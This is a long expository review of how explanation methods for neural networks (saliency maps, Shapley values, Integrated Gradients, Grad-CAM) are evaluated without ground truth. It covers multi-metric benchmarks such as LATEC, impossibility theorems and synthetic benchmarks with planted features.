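# Evaluating AI explanations without ground truth: metrics, their disagreements, and multi-metric benchmarks such as LATEC

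## What is being scored when an explanation is evaluated?

Explainable AI research studies how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of it concerns deep neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions of learned numbers, too many for anyone to follow. A common tool is the explanation method, which takes a trained model and one input and produces an *attribution*, a list of numbers, one per input feature, for how much each feature contributed to the output. When the input is an image, the features are its pixels, and software can display the numbers as colours over the picture to make a *saliency map*, often called a heatmap.

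There are many explanation methods, and two of them may give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluation. A user must then decide which to believe. For an ordinary trained network, nobody has a *ground truth*, an independently known correct explanation, to compare them with. Researchers instead use *metrics*, formulas that score an attribution on some quality a good explanation should have. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 such metrics to 17 explanation methods.

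### From one image to a rank

Klein and colleagues illustrate their methods with a picture of a runway. Suppose a classifier trained to sort aerial scenes into 45 kinds receives this picture at 224 by 224 pixels. It returns one number for each kind, and the number for "runway" is the highest. An explanation method then takes the classifier, the picture and the class "runway", and returns an attribution of 50,176 numbers, one per pixel. Displayed as saliency maps, the attributions from different methods all highlight the runway, but some show fine speckles and others a broad smear.

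A metric turns such a map into a single number. One popular kind, the deletion metric, removes pixels in batches, starting with those with the highest attributions, and records the classifier's output for "runway" after each batch. If the map picked out pixels that mattered, the output should drop early. The map's score on this picture is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score is better. The evaluator repeats this for every competing method over a sample of pictures, then ranks the methods by their typical score.

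A network built for 50,176 pixels cannot accept 50,175, so an evaluator who "removes" a pixel has to replace it with another value, called the *baseline value*. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for tabular data, describes the aim as a neutral reference point and lists the usual candidates: a constant such as zero, the mean or median of the feature, or a value drawn from elsewhere in the dataset. For images, zero often means black, and blur is another option. None of these is obviously neutral. A black patch removes very little from a night photograph but adds a conspicuous object to a snowfield. Many metrics need a baseline value to score an attribution, and several explanation methods also need one to compute it.

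Scores from different metrics are on different scales. One metric returns a correlation between −1 and 1, another a squared error with no upper limit, and a third a count of pixels above some threshold. Klein and colleagues compare ranks instead because, they say, the raw scores have no meaning in themselves and can be extremely skewed. But ranks leave out the size of the differences between scores. If three methods score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 on a metric where higher is better, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, even though the first two are nearly tied and the third is far behind. Ranks are also purely relative, so the best of 17 methods may still be a bad one. Klein and colleagues accept this limit and present LATEC as a comparison between methods rather than a judgment of whether any one of them is faithful.

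A method's rank also depends on the metric. On LATEC's image data, the Occlusion method ranks second of 17 under one faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Correlation, and sixteenth under another, Pixel Flipping.

### Where the attributions come from

Explanation methods fall into a few families that differ in how much access to the model they need and how they compute their numbers.

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs. It covers one patch of the image with a baseline value, measures how much the class score falls, and repeats this across the whole image. A patch gets a high attribution if covering it lowers the score a lot, so the patch size determines how detailed the attribution map is.

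Local surrogate methods also use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each with some groups of pixels switched off, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs. The coefficients of that model become the attributions. Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression and weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

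Gradient methods use the network's internals to compute derivatives. Vanilla Gradient takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. This can mislead when the score has levelled off, because a pixel that raised the score a lot may then have a derivative near zero. Integrated Gradients addresses this by accumulating derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with a sample of baseline images, so the user does not have to choose one.

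Class activation maps apply to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. The last layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of the family, gives each feature map a weight based on the gradient and adds the weighted maps together. It then enlarges the sum to the size of the image, so its maps look like soft blobs.

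Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that fed into that layer, until each pixel has a share. The user has to choose the rules for dividing the score, which differ between types of layer.

Attention maps exist only for transformers, which split an image into patches and compute weights for how much each patch draws on every other. Raw attention displays these weights from late in the network, and rollout combines them across layers. Both show what the network attended to regardless of the class being explained. Another variant filters the weights with LRP to tie them to one class.

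### The qualities that metrics try to measure

Klein and colleagues sort their metrics under three criteria. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with the input. *Robustness* is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method is not robust if noise too faint to affect the prediction moves the bright area from the runway to the grass. *Complexity* is how widely importance is spread over the features. It is a proxy for how hard the explanation is to read, on the assumption that people can take in a few important features more easily than thousands of slightly important ones. Other authors use other names, such as "fidelity" for faithfulness and "stability" for robustness.

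An explanation can have some of these qualities and completely lack others. A method that marks the same central pixel in every image would be perfectly robust and as simple as possible, but it would reveal nothing about any model. A good result on robustness or complexity is therefore useful only if the explanation is also at least partly faithful, and most of the debate in this field is about faithfulness.

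People easily confuse faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many researchers conflate the two, and they argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. Their reason is that people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation of it was right would not need the explanation. People can judge only whether the explanation matches their own idea of how the task should be done. A saliency map that marks the rails in a photograph of a train looks like a mistake, but it is correct if the model recognises trains by their rails.

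People may make better decisions with explanations than without them even if the explanations are unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that explains a text classifier. The system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although every explanation was false. The example seems right to me only as a point about faithfulness, which is all Jacovi and Goldberg intend, since such a system would still be useful.

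### When a map misstates the model

A saliency map and the model it explains can each be at fault, and a reader cannot tell which by inspecting the map. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a bird. If the heatmap highlights the bird, either the model is sound and the explanation is faithful, or the model used the background and the explanation fails to show it. If the heatmap highlights the background, either the model is flawed and the explanation correctly shows this, or the model is sound and the explanation is wrong.

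Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced a case of this in chest scans to an averaging step in Grad-CAM. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 over the lung and 6 over the heart, and the network's last layer multiplies these by 5 and 0. The lung then adds 10 to the class score and the heart adds nothing. Grad-CAM averages the two multipliers and applies the result, 2.5, to both organs, which gives the lung 5 and the heart 15. The map is therefore brightest over the heart, which had no effect on the score. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and keeps the 10 and the 0.

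For convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's values are provably the terms the network adds up to get its score. The proof does not extend to other networks, except some on which HiResCAM and Grad-CAM coincide. It also applies only to the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer, which still has to be stretched over the image. Within those limits, HiResCAM provides a reference for detecting errors in Grad-CAM. On scans with two different lung abnormalities, HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs, while Grad-CAM, applied to the same model and scans, highlighted the heart and the body wall. These are selected examples, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

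A clinician could easily act on such a map. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a study of breast ultrasound, advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edges of the tumour. This advice is sensible if the heatmap is faithful, but a radiologist who applied it to the Grad-CAM maps of the chest scans would have set aside predictions that did rest on the lungs. The reverse error is probably worse because nothing looks wrong. If the map highlights the lesion but the model relied on a scanner artefact, the map gives the radiologist a reason to trust an untrustworthy prediction.

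People do not seem well placed to judge a map's faithfulness by looking at it. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps of everyday photographs, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without saying which was which. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object; for sofas the split was 80% to 13%. HiResCAM is provably exact for the type of network used, so the maps that looked more focused on the object were the less faithful ones.

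Developers face the same problem when they use explanations to look for defects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, some of which carried a hospital's tag. They confirmed that some of the models ignored the tag, then computed saliency maps for those models on tagged images. All four gradient-based methods they tried still tended to highlight the tag, so a developer who trusted the maps would have tried to fix a fault that did not exist.

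They also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some of the classifiers were defective because they relied on a planted artefact. Among participants who had no warning of this, those who saw only predictions gave the defective models a median rating of 4. Those who also saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, gave them a median of 3. The maps therefore lowered the ratings, but not enough for participants to reject the models. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps and had been warned also gave the defective models a median of 3, compared with 4 for the sound ones.

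## Why is there no correct explanation to compare against?

Adebayo and colleagues could tell that their saliency maps were wrong because they had already confirmed that the models ignored the hospital's tag. An evaluator of an ordinary network has no such knowledge, for three reasons. First, training data do not record a model's reasons. Second, human annotations record how people would do the task, which may not be how the model does it. Third, even for someone who understood the network completely, "contribution" would have several reasonable definitions, which can give different numbers for the same model and input.

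### Labels for outputs, none for reasons

A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as an aerial photograph labeled "runway". To test it, a developer holds some examples back, runs the classifier on them and counts the mistakes. The dataset doesn't record which pixels the classifier relied on, so nobody can count the mistakes in an explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call explanation an inherently unsupervised problem for this reason.

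No one could write a single correct explanation and reuse it for every network, because the reasons for a prediction belong to the trained model, not to the data. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained several models on the same data and task, changing only the random seed. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which few segments should matter. The study suggests that the networks had probably learned different but equally valid internal representations. The attribution methods may also have added some of the variation, and the maps alone are not enough to separate the two causes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, set formal requirements for attribution methods because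 of a similar difficulty. When an attribution looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the data, the network or the method is responsible.

Developers have all of the network's weights and can trace its whole computation. But an attribution has only one number per pixel, so someone still has to decide how to condense millions of multiplications into those numbers.

### Human annotations answer a different question

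People can mark the regions or words they consider decisive, and an evaluator can then measure how well an attribution matches the marks. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using this to test faithfulness. Explanations must also cover wrong predictions, and marks showing how to reach the right answer are little help in judging how a model reached a wrong one. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert may also reject a correct explanation if the model has learned a real pattern that nobody in the field knows yet.

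Even when a map highlights exactly the region an expert marked, the model may have used a different feature of that region than the expert did. In the electrocardiogram study's example, a map highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat's trace. The model might have used the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it. A cardiologist who circled the same wave might have had any of these in mind.

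Training a model to imitate human annotations can make its explanations less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a system with two parts, a selector that highlights words in a film review and a predictor that classifies the review from those words alone. The reviewer liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so that changing the word to "Hawaii" would flip the system's classification. Human annotators would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate them will highlight "disappointed" instead. The highlight would match the annotation exactly but omit the word that decided the classification.

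### One function, three attributions

A small function shows why definitions matter even when the model is fully known. Let f(x1, x2, x3) = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, where max returns the larger value. The input (1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1.5. The baseline is 0 for every feature, which gives an output of 0. How much did each feature contribute to the 1.5?

One way to answer is to remove one feature at a time from the full input. Setting only x1 or only x2 to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. Setting only x3 to 0 lowers the output from 1.5 to 1. The attribution is therefore (0, 0, 0.5).

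Another way is to start from the baseline and set one feature at a time to 1. Setting x1 or x2 alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and setting x3 alone raises it to 0.5, so the attribution is now (1, 1, 0.5).

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the three features could be added. Whichever of x1 and x2 is added earlier contributes 1, and the other contributes nothing. Each is added earlier in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5. The feature x3 always contributes 0.5, so its value is also 0.5.

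| Definition of contribution | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the feature alone is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in output when the feature alone is added | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The definitions also rank the features differently, although the arithmetic in every row is correct. Under removal, x3 is the most important feature, under addition it is the least important, and under Shapley values all three tie.

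All three agree about x3 because its effect does not depend on the other features. In a linear model this is true of every feature, so the disagreement disappears. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and two related methods all return exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. Disagreement arises when features interact, as x1 and x2 do here, and deep networks are useful largely because they can represent interactions.

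Requiring attributions to add up to the output being explained, a property called completeness, does not identify a single correct explanation. Only the Shapley row has this property, and combining it with a few other requirements leaves Shapley values as the only possible answer, but other methods are complete too. Suppose x1 rises slightly, to 1.01, so that the output becomes 1.51. The Shapley values barely change, to (0.51, 0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients instead gives (1.01, 0, 0.5), which also sums to 1.51. It gives x2 no credit because x1 is always the larger of the two along the path the method follows, even though they end only 0.01 apart.

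Shapley values also have no single definition. They require the model's output when some features are absent, and there are several ways to define absence. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) finds that the versions in use give very different results, and argues that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice. Some versions give credit to features that the model never reads. This can happen when "absent" means averaging over the values that the feature usually takes alongside the features still present. If the example had a fourth feature that always equaled x3 in the data and that the function ignored, knowing it would be as good as knowing x3, and the two would share the credit equally.

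Grouping x1 and x2 as one unit removes the disagreement in this example, because removal, addition and Shapley values then all give 1 to the pair and 0.5 to x3. Similarly, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that for some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, attributions to single features fail where attributions to groups can succeed. However, users have to know which features belong together, and grouped attributions don't show how the members of a group share the credit.

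### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A user might accept several definitions of contribution if any of them gave reliable information about the model's behaviour. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods that are both complete and linear do not guarantee this. Linear means that if a model is a weighted sum of simpler models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes Kernel SHAP, have both properties. Removing features one at a time is not complete, as the first row of the table shows, so the theorems do not apply to it.

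Suppose a lending model uses only income, and its approval score is 0.3 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.5 at an applicant's income of £50,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.2. Between those incomes, the score could rise steadily, level off at 0.5 from £40,000, or peak at 0.6 at £40,000 and still be falling at £50,000. The attribution is 0.2 in all three cases, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in the first, leave it unchanged in the second, and lower it in the third.

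Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this by treating the user's inference as a statistical test. The user sees the attribution and applies a rule to choose between two rival claims about how the model behaves near an input. The rule's score is the accuracy it guarantees over all models for which the first claim is true, plus the accuracy it guarantees over all models for which the second is true. A coin toss guarantees 0.5 for each, a score of 1. For complete and linear attribution methods, no rule can guarantee a score above 1.

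The theorems assume that the class of models is rich enough to include models that differ near the input in the way the user cares about, but bend elsewhere so that their attributions are equal. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and say that neural networks easily qualify. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere and can be read from the attribution.

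The result covers two common uses of attributions. In recourse, a person wants to know which change to an input would improve the model's output. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output depends on something like a watermark. In both cases, a high or low attribution from a complete and linear method does not guarantee a better answer than guessing. The result is about the worst case, so a rule may still work well on the networks that people train. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report experiments in which the problem appears in neural networks on real data, not only in functions built for the proof.

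The theorems do not rule out every inference. Vanilla Gradient, which is not complete, can answer questions about sufficiently small changes to the input because it measures the slope at that point. A user can also skip attributions and query the model many times around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. However, part of the appeal of attributions is that they take little computation, and Integrated Gradients needs only a few calls to the gradient.

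### The missing problem statement

Anyone can check a sorting program's output without knowing how the program works, because a correct output is simply one with the items in order. Haufe and colleagues argue that explanation methods have no such definition of a correct output. Their example is LIME, whose inventors did not define which features it should highlight. The algorithm defines importance, so LIME's output is correct by construction and no test could show it to be wrong.

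Researchers have proposed axioms as standards, but Haufe and colleagues regard these as sanity checks rather than definitions of correctness. The sensitivity axiom, for example, has two requirements. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the model's output also differs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. If the model does not depend on a feature, its attribution must be zero. Removal, addition and Shapley values, as defined for the max function, all meet both requirements but still give different attributions to x1 and x2.

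They propose starting with the person who needs the information. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model unduly relies on sex or race, a physician whether a diagnosis relies on something biologically irrelevant, and a developer which features the model could do without. No single attribution answers all three questions. The developer's question is about the model alone, but the regulator's also depends on the data, since a model may use a protected attribute to subtract its influence from another feature. The proposal is therefore that researchers first find out what their users need, then define that need as a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would then analyze the method and test it on data with known answers, and assess robustness and similar qualities last.

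This order of work can also reveal that the available data cannot answer a question. Haufe and colleagues cite a formal treatment showing that the recourse task generally requires complete knowledge of the causes that generated the data. Such knowledge is rarely available. They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a formalisation is the right one, and they rely on agreement between people from different disciplines to check it.

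Jacovi and Goldberg find the same gap in the notion of faithfulness. They surveyed how researchers tested it and found no consistent formal definition, only three assumptions that different tests rely on. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar. The third, which underlies heatmaps, is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, but this is false for the max function. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, rather than declare it faithful or not.

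In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". In some systems, a selector highlights words and a predictor sees only those words, so researchers usually accept the highlights as faithful. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights, for instance by highlighting the start of a text for one class and the end for another. These highlights would still count as faithful, even though they would be useless to a reader. To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights alone. On a news dataset, it scored between 35% and 42% for three such systems, compared with 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the positions, but the usual definition of faithfulness would allow it.

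They propose settling what an explanation claims before asking whether the claim is true. This includes specifying what the outcome is being compared with. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" explains why she drank at all, but not why she chose water over tea. Likewise, the pixels that distinguish a runway from a forest may not be the ones that distinguish it from a motorway. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) builds on this view and treats faithfulness as a common requirement that leaves several choices open.

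### Questions that can be checked

Some claims about a model can still be checked. Running the model twice shows how the output changes when a feature takes a different value. Replacing x1 by 0 in the max function leaves the output at 1.5, however importance is defined. With three features, each either present or at the baseline, there are eight combinations, and anyone can compute the output for each. Removal, addition and Shapley values summarize those eight outputs in different ways.

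A developer can test the watermark question in the same way, by removing the watermark from a thousand images, or adding it to a thousand others, and counting how often the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorems that once a user has a concrete task, querying the model repeatedly can work better for that task than SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

However, each test shows only the effect of the particular replacement it makes. Replacing x1 alone suggests that x1 does not matter, and only replacing x1 and x2 together reveals that the output depends on the pair. For a picture of 50,176 pixels, the number of possible combinations has more than 15,000 digits, so an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of them. The evaluator must also choose the replacement value, and a poor choice can produce an image unlike anything the network saw in training. The output then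 shows how the network responds to that image, but it may reveal little about how the network handled the original picture.

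## Can ground truth be built on purpose?

A researcher who controls the data or the model can know part of the correct explanation in advance. With synthetic images, the researcher knows where the useful information is. By altering the data, the researcher can force a network to rely on a chosen feature. A researcher who sets the network's weights by hand knows the whole computation, but still has to define what counts as an input's "contribution" to the output.

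### Pictures with a known relevant region

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 coloured solids on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 answers. The software that draws the scene also produces a mask of the pixels that belong to the sphere. This mask is the ground truth, on the assumption that most of the attribution should fall on the object the question asks about. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions like this one, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly.

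Arras and colleagues convert a map's values to positive numbers, then score the map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the sum of the attributions inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask has 500 pixels and 350 of the 500 highest-scoring pixels lie inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.7.

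The table gives the mean mass accuracy on correctly answered questions for five of the ten methods they compared. Gradient×Input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value.

| Method | All questions | Questions about large, visible objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

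Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods. LRP leads in both columns, but Vanilla Gradient goes from far behind Integrated Gradients to slightly ahead of it when the objects are large. So even with a fixed ground truth, the ranking depends partly on which questions the evaluator includes.

These scores are also better than an ordinary user should expect. Arras and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the one that scored best against the masks, but someone explaining a real network has no masks to tune against. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline image that matched the average colour of the scenes, but only 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

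The masks mark where the answer is, but the network may have used other parts of the image. To test this, Arras and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so the network probably relied mainly on the target object for the other questions too. But it may also have needed information from the other solids to identify the right one. Integrated Gradients placed over 90% of its attribution on solids and 71% on the target, and we can't tell from the mask whether the difference is an error or reflects the network's use of the other solids. For harder questions, such as how many objects are left of the grey cube, Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they made three different masks.

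*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses simpler shapes in harder surroundings. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. Another task moves and rotates the shapes. In a third, every image contains both shapes. The generator either adds or subtracts each one, and the class depends on whether their signs match.

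The study trained several types of network on 40,000 pictures per task and applied 16 explanation methods to them. One of its scores uses essentially the same formula as mass accuracy, and another measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shape. No method was best in every case. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, a Laplace filter, which detects edges and doesn't use the network, outperformed nearly all the methods on the task with moving shapes and the task with paired signs.

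This comparison is a little unfair to the methods because the correlated backgrounds are smooth, so an edge filter finds little in them except the planted shape. Clark and colleagues also caution that the moving shapes had to be unusually conspicuous for the networks to learn the task. Still, a method that inspects the network should improve on a filter that does not, and most methods showed no measurable improvement on these tasks.

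### A useful feature with no relation to the target

Most methods also scored worse on correlated backgrounds than on uncorrelated noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to *suppressor variables*, features that have no statistical relation to the target on their own but help a model remove noise from other features. In a photograph, for example, part of the background may show how strong the lighting is, and a model can use this to correct the brightness of the object.

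A two-pixel example shows the effect. Let y be the class, either 1 or −1, and let n be the lighting, which varies independently of the class. A pixel on the object is x1 = y + n, and a pixel on the background is x2 = n. The model f = x1 − x2 always returns y. It gives x1 and x2 weights of equal magnitude, although x2 alone contains no information about the class.

With a baseline of 0, each pixel contributes its weight times its value to this linear model's output, and Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give this same value. Here are two pictures of class 1 under different lighting.

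| Lighting n | x1 | x2 | Output | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second picture, the background pixel gets all the credit. This describes the model correctly, since setting x2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. But Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target or is tied to it by construction. Under that definition, any credit given to x2 is a false positive. Their version of mass accuracy, which uses absolute values, would score the exact contributions at 4/7, or 0.57, for the first picture and at 0 for the second. Stronger lighting could make the contribution of x2 arbitrarily large. Clark and colleagues cite a proof by Wilming and colleagues that many popular methods behave this way on a two-feature linear problem.

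The disagreement is about what an explanation should show. Clark and colleagues argue that users often expect highlighted features to be related to the target. A doctor who sees healthy tissue highlighted might take it for a sign of disease, when the model only used it to correct for noise. That concern is reasonable, but an attribution that omitted the tissue would misstate what the model does. A low score on *XAI-TRIS* may therefore mean that a method failed, or that it faithfully described a network that uses the background. The benchmark tests whether explanations identify features related to the target, which is different from faithfulness.

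PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed for the suppressor problem, do not solve it in general either. They did well on the simplest task but did not generalise to most of the non-linear ones. Research on such false positives continues in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which uses the same tetromino pictures.

### Features that a model has to use

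A planted feature is a better test of faithfulness if the model cannot do its task without it. Suppose a researcher assigns new labels to a set of photographs at random and stamps a small blue square on every photograph with label 1. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the labels, so a model that beats chance on new photographs must use the square. A saliency map that assigns no importance to the square on a stamped photograph is probably wrong.

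Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets to create ground truth of this sort. They tested saliency maps, attention, and rationales (passages of text that a model selects as the basis for its prediction) and found several deficiencies. They recommend that developers test new methods this way before deploying them. The ground truth is still somewhat uncertain, because the model might need only one corner of the square, in which case a map that highlights only that corner would be right.

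Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, rely on a weaker claim, that a feature matters more to one model than to another. Suppose two networks learn from the same pictures of a dog pasted onto a street, one to name the animal and the other to name the place. Nobody knows how much the dog contributes in either network, but it should contribute more in the first. Their metrics compare attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to assign importance to features that matter less.

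Language models allow a similar test. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a small Llama model to reply with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They measured how much of each attribution fell on the trigger, using 1,000 prompts for most methods and 100 for Shapley sampling, which is slow. Feature ablation, which removes one piece of the prompt at a time, scored 1.00. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Integrated Gradients probably scored low because the path it follows between two words has no meaningful intermediate states.

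Ablation's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the planted rule makes the reply depend on the presence of one word, and ablation tests exactly that. Lee and colleagues also had to damage the model to get such clear results, so a model with a very clear planted answer may be unusual. A second version, which kept more of its ordinary abilities, responded to the trigger less reliably. The best score any method achieved on it was only 0.08, although the methods ranked in the same order.

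*FunnyBirds* (Hesse et al., 2023) measures the effect of each feature on the network instead of prescribing which feature the network must use. Its dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Because software renders the birds, an evaluator can produce the same bird without its beak, rather than covering the beak with a black patch. The evaluator can then compare the resulting change in the class score with the attribution that a method gives to the beak's pixels. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these parts cannot turn it into a valid member of another species.

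Five parts also give only 32 combinations, so an evaluator could run the network on all of them. As with the max function, the definitions of contribution can still disagree, for instance when either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify the species.

### Networks with known weights

Lee and colleagues also built small networks by setting the weights by hand. Each network has one simple behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. In one network, a category determines how much another feature affects the output. They derived the correct attributions by resetting inputs to a baseline, usually 0. They scored most methods by the mean squared error from the correct attributions, so lower scores are better.

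On a plain weighted sum, six of the seven methods and variants tested had no measurable error, and the seventh, a version of LIME, had an error of 0.005. On the network with interacting features, Integrated Gradients again had none, while Shapley sampling had an error of 0.073. That error may come from how the benchmark defines importance rather than from a flaw in the method. Suppose a model outputs a young client's salary unchanged and triples an old client's, and the baseline is a young client with no salary. An old client with a salary of 1 gets an output of 3. Resetting the salary to 0 lowers the output by 3, but the Shapley value of the salary is only 2, because the client's age gets a share of the credit for the interaction. A benchmark that defines importance by resetting will count the difference as an error even though the Shapley value is exact.

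Even for linear models, an evaluator still has to choose whether an explanation should return the model's coefficients or the inputs' contributions. OpenXAI, for example, scores explanations of logistic regression models against the coefficients. In the two-pixel model, the coefficients are 1 and −1 for every picture, but the contributions were 4 and −3 under one lighting and 0 and 1 under the other.

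Some errors do not depend on such choices. Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which certain features add the same amount to the score of every class. These features cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so they should get no attribution. But DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, had an average error of 62.9 in Captum, a widely used software library, because Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. When Lee and colleagues applied the step where DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended, the error fell to zero.

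### Networks that ignore the planted pattern

Of the networks discussed here, only the hand-built ones are known by design to use particular features. A trained network may rely on something other than a planted pattern, so comparing an explanation with that pattern can penalise a correct explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* about graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Researchers often test explanations of these networks by planting a small pattern of nodes, called a motif, and checking whether the explanation recovers it.

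*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several of their reasons why this can fail. Suppose one class contains motif A and the other motif B. A network might detect only B and answer "A" by default, using a constant built into its output. It would classify every graph correctly without using motif A, so an explanation that highlighted A would be false. A strange explanation may also correctly describe a poorly trained network.

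The simplest task in *XAI-TRIS* has the same weakness. A network could look only at the top left corner and choose the class by whether it finds a T there. Clark and colleagues partly allow for this by counting both locations as relevant in every picture, and their mass score does not penalise a map for leaving one out. They acknowledge that a model using only some of the relevant pixels must count as equally correct.

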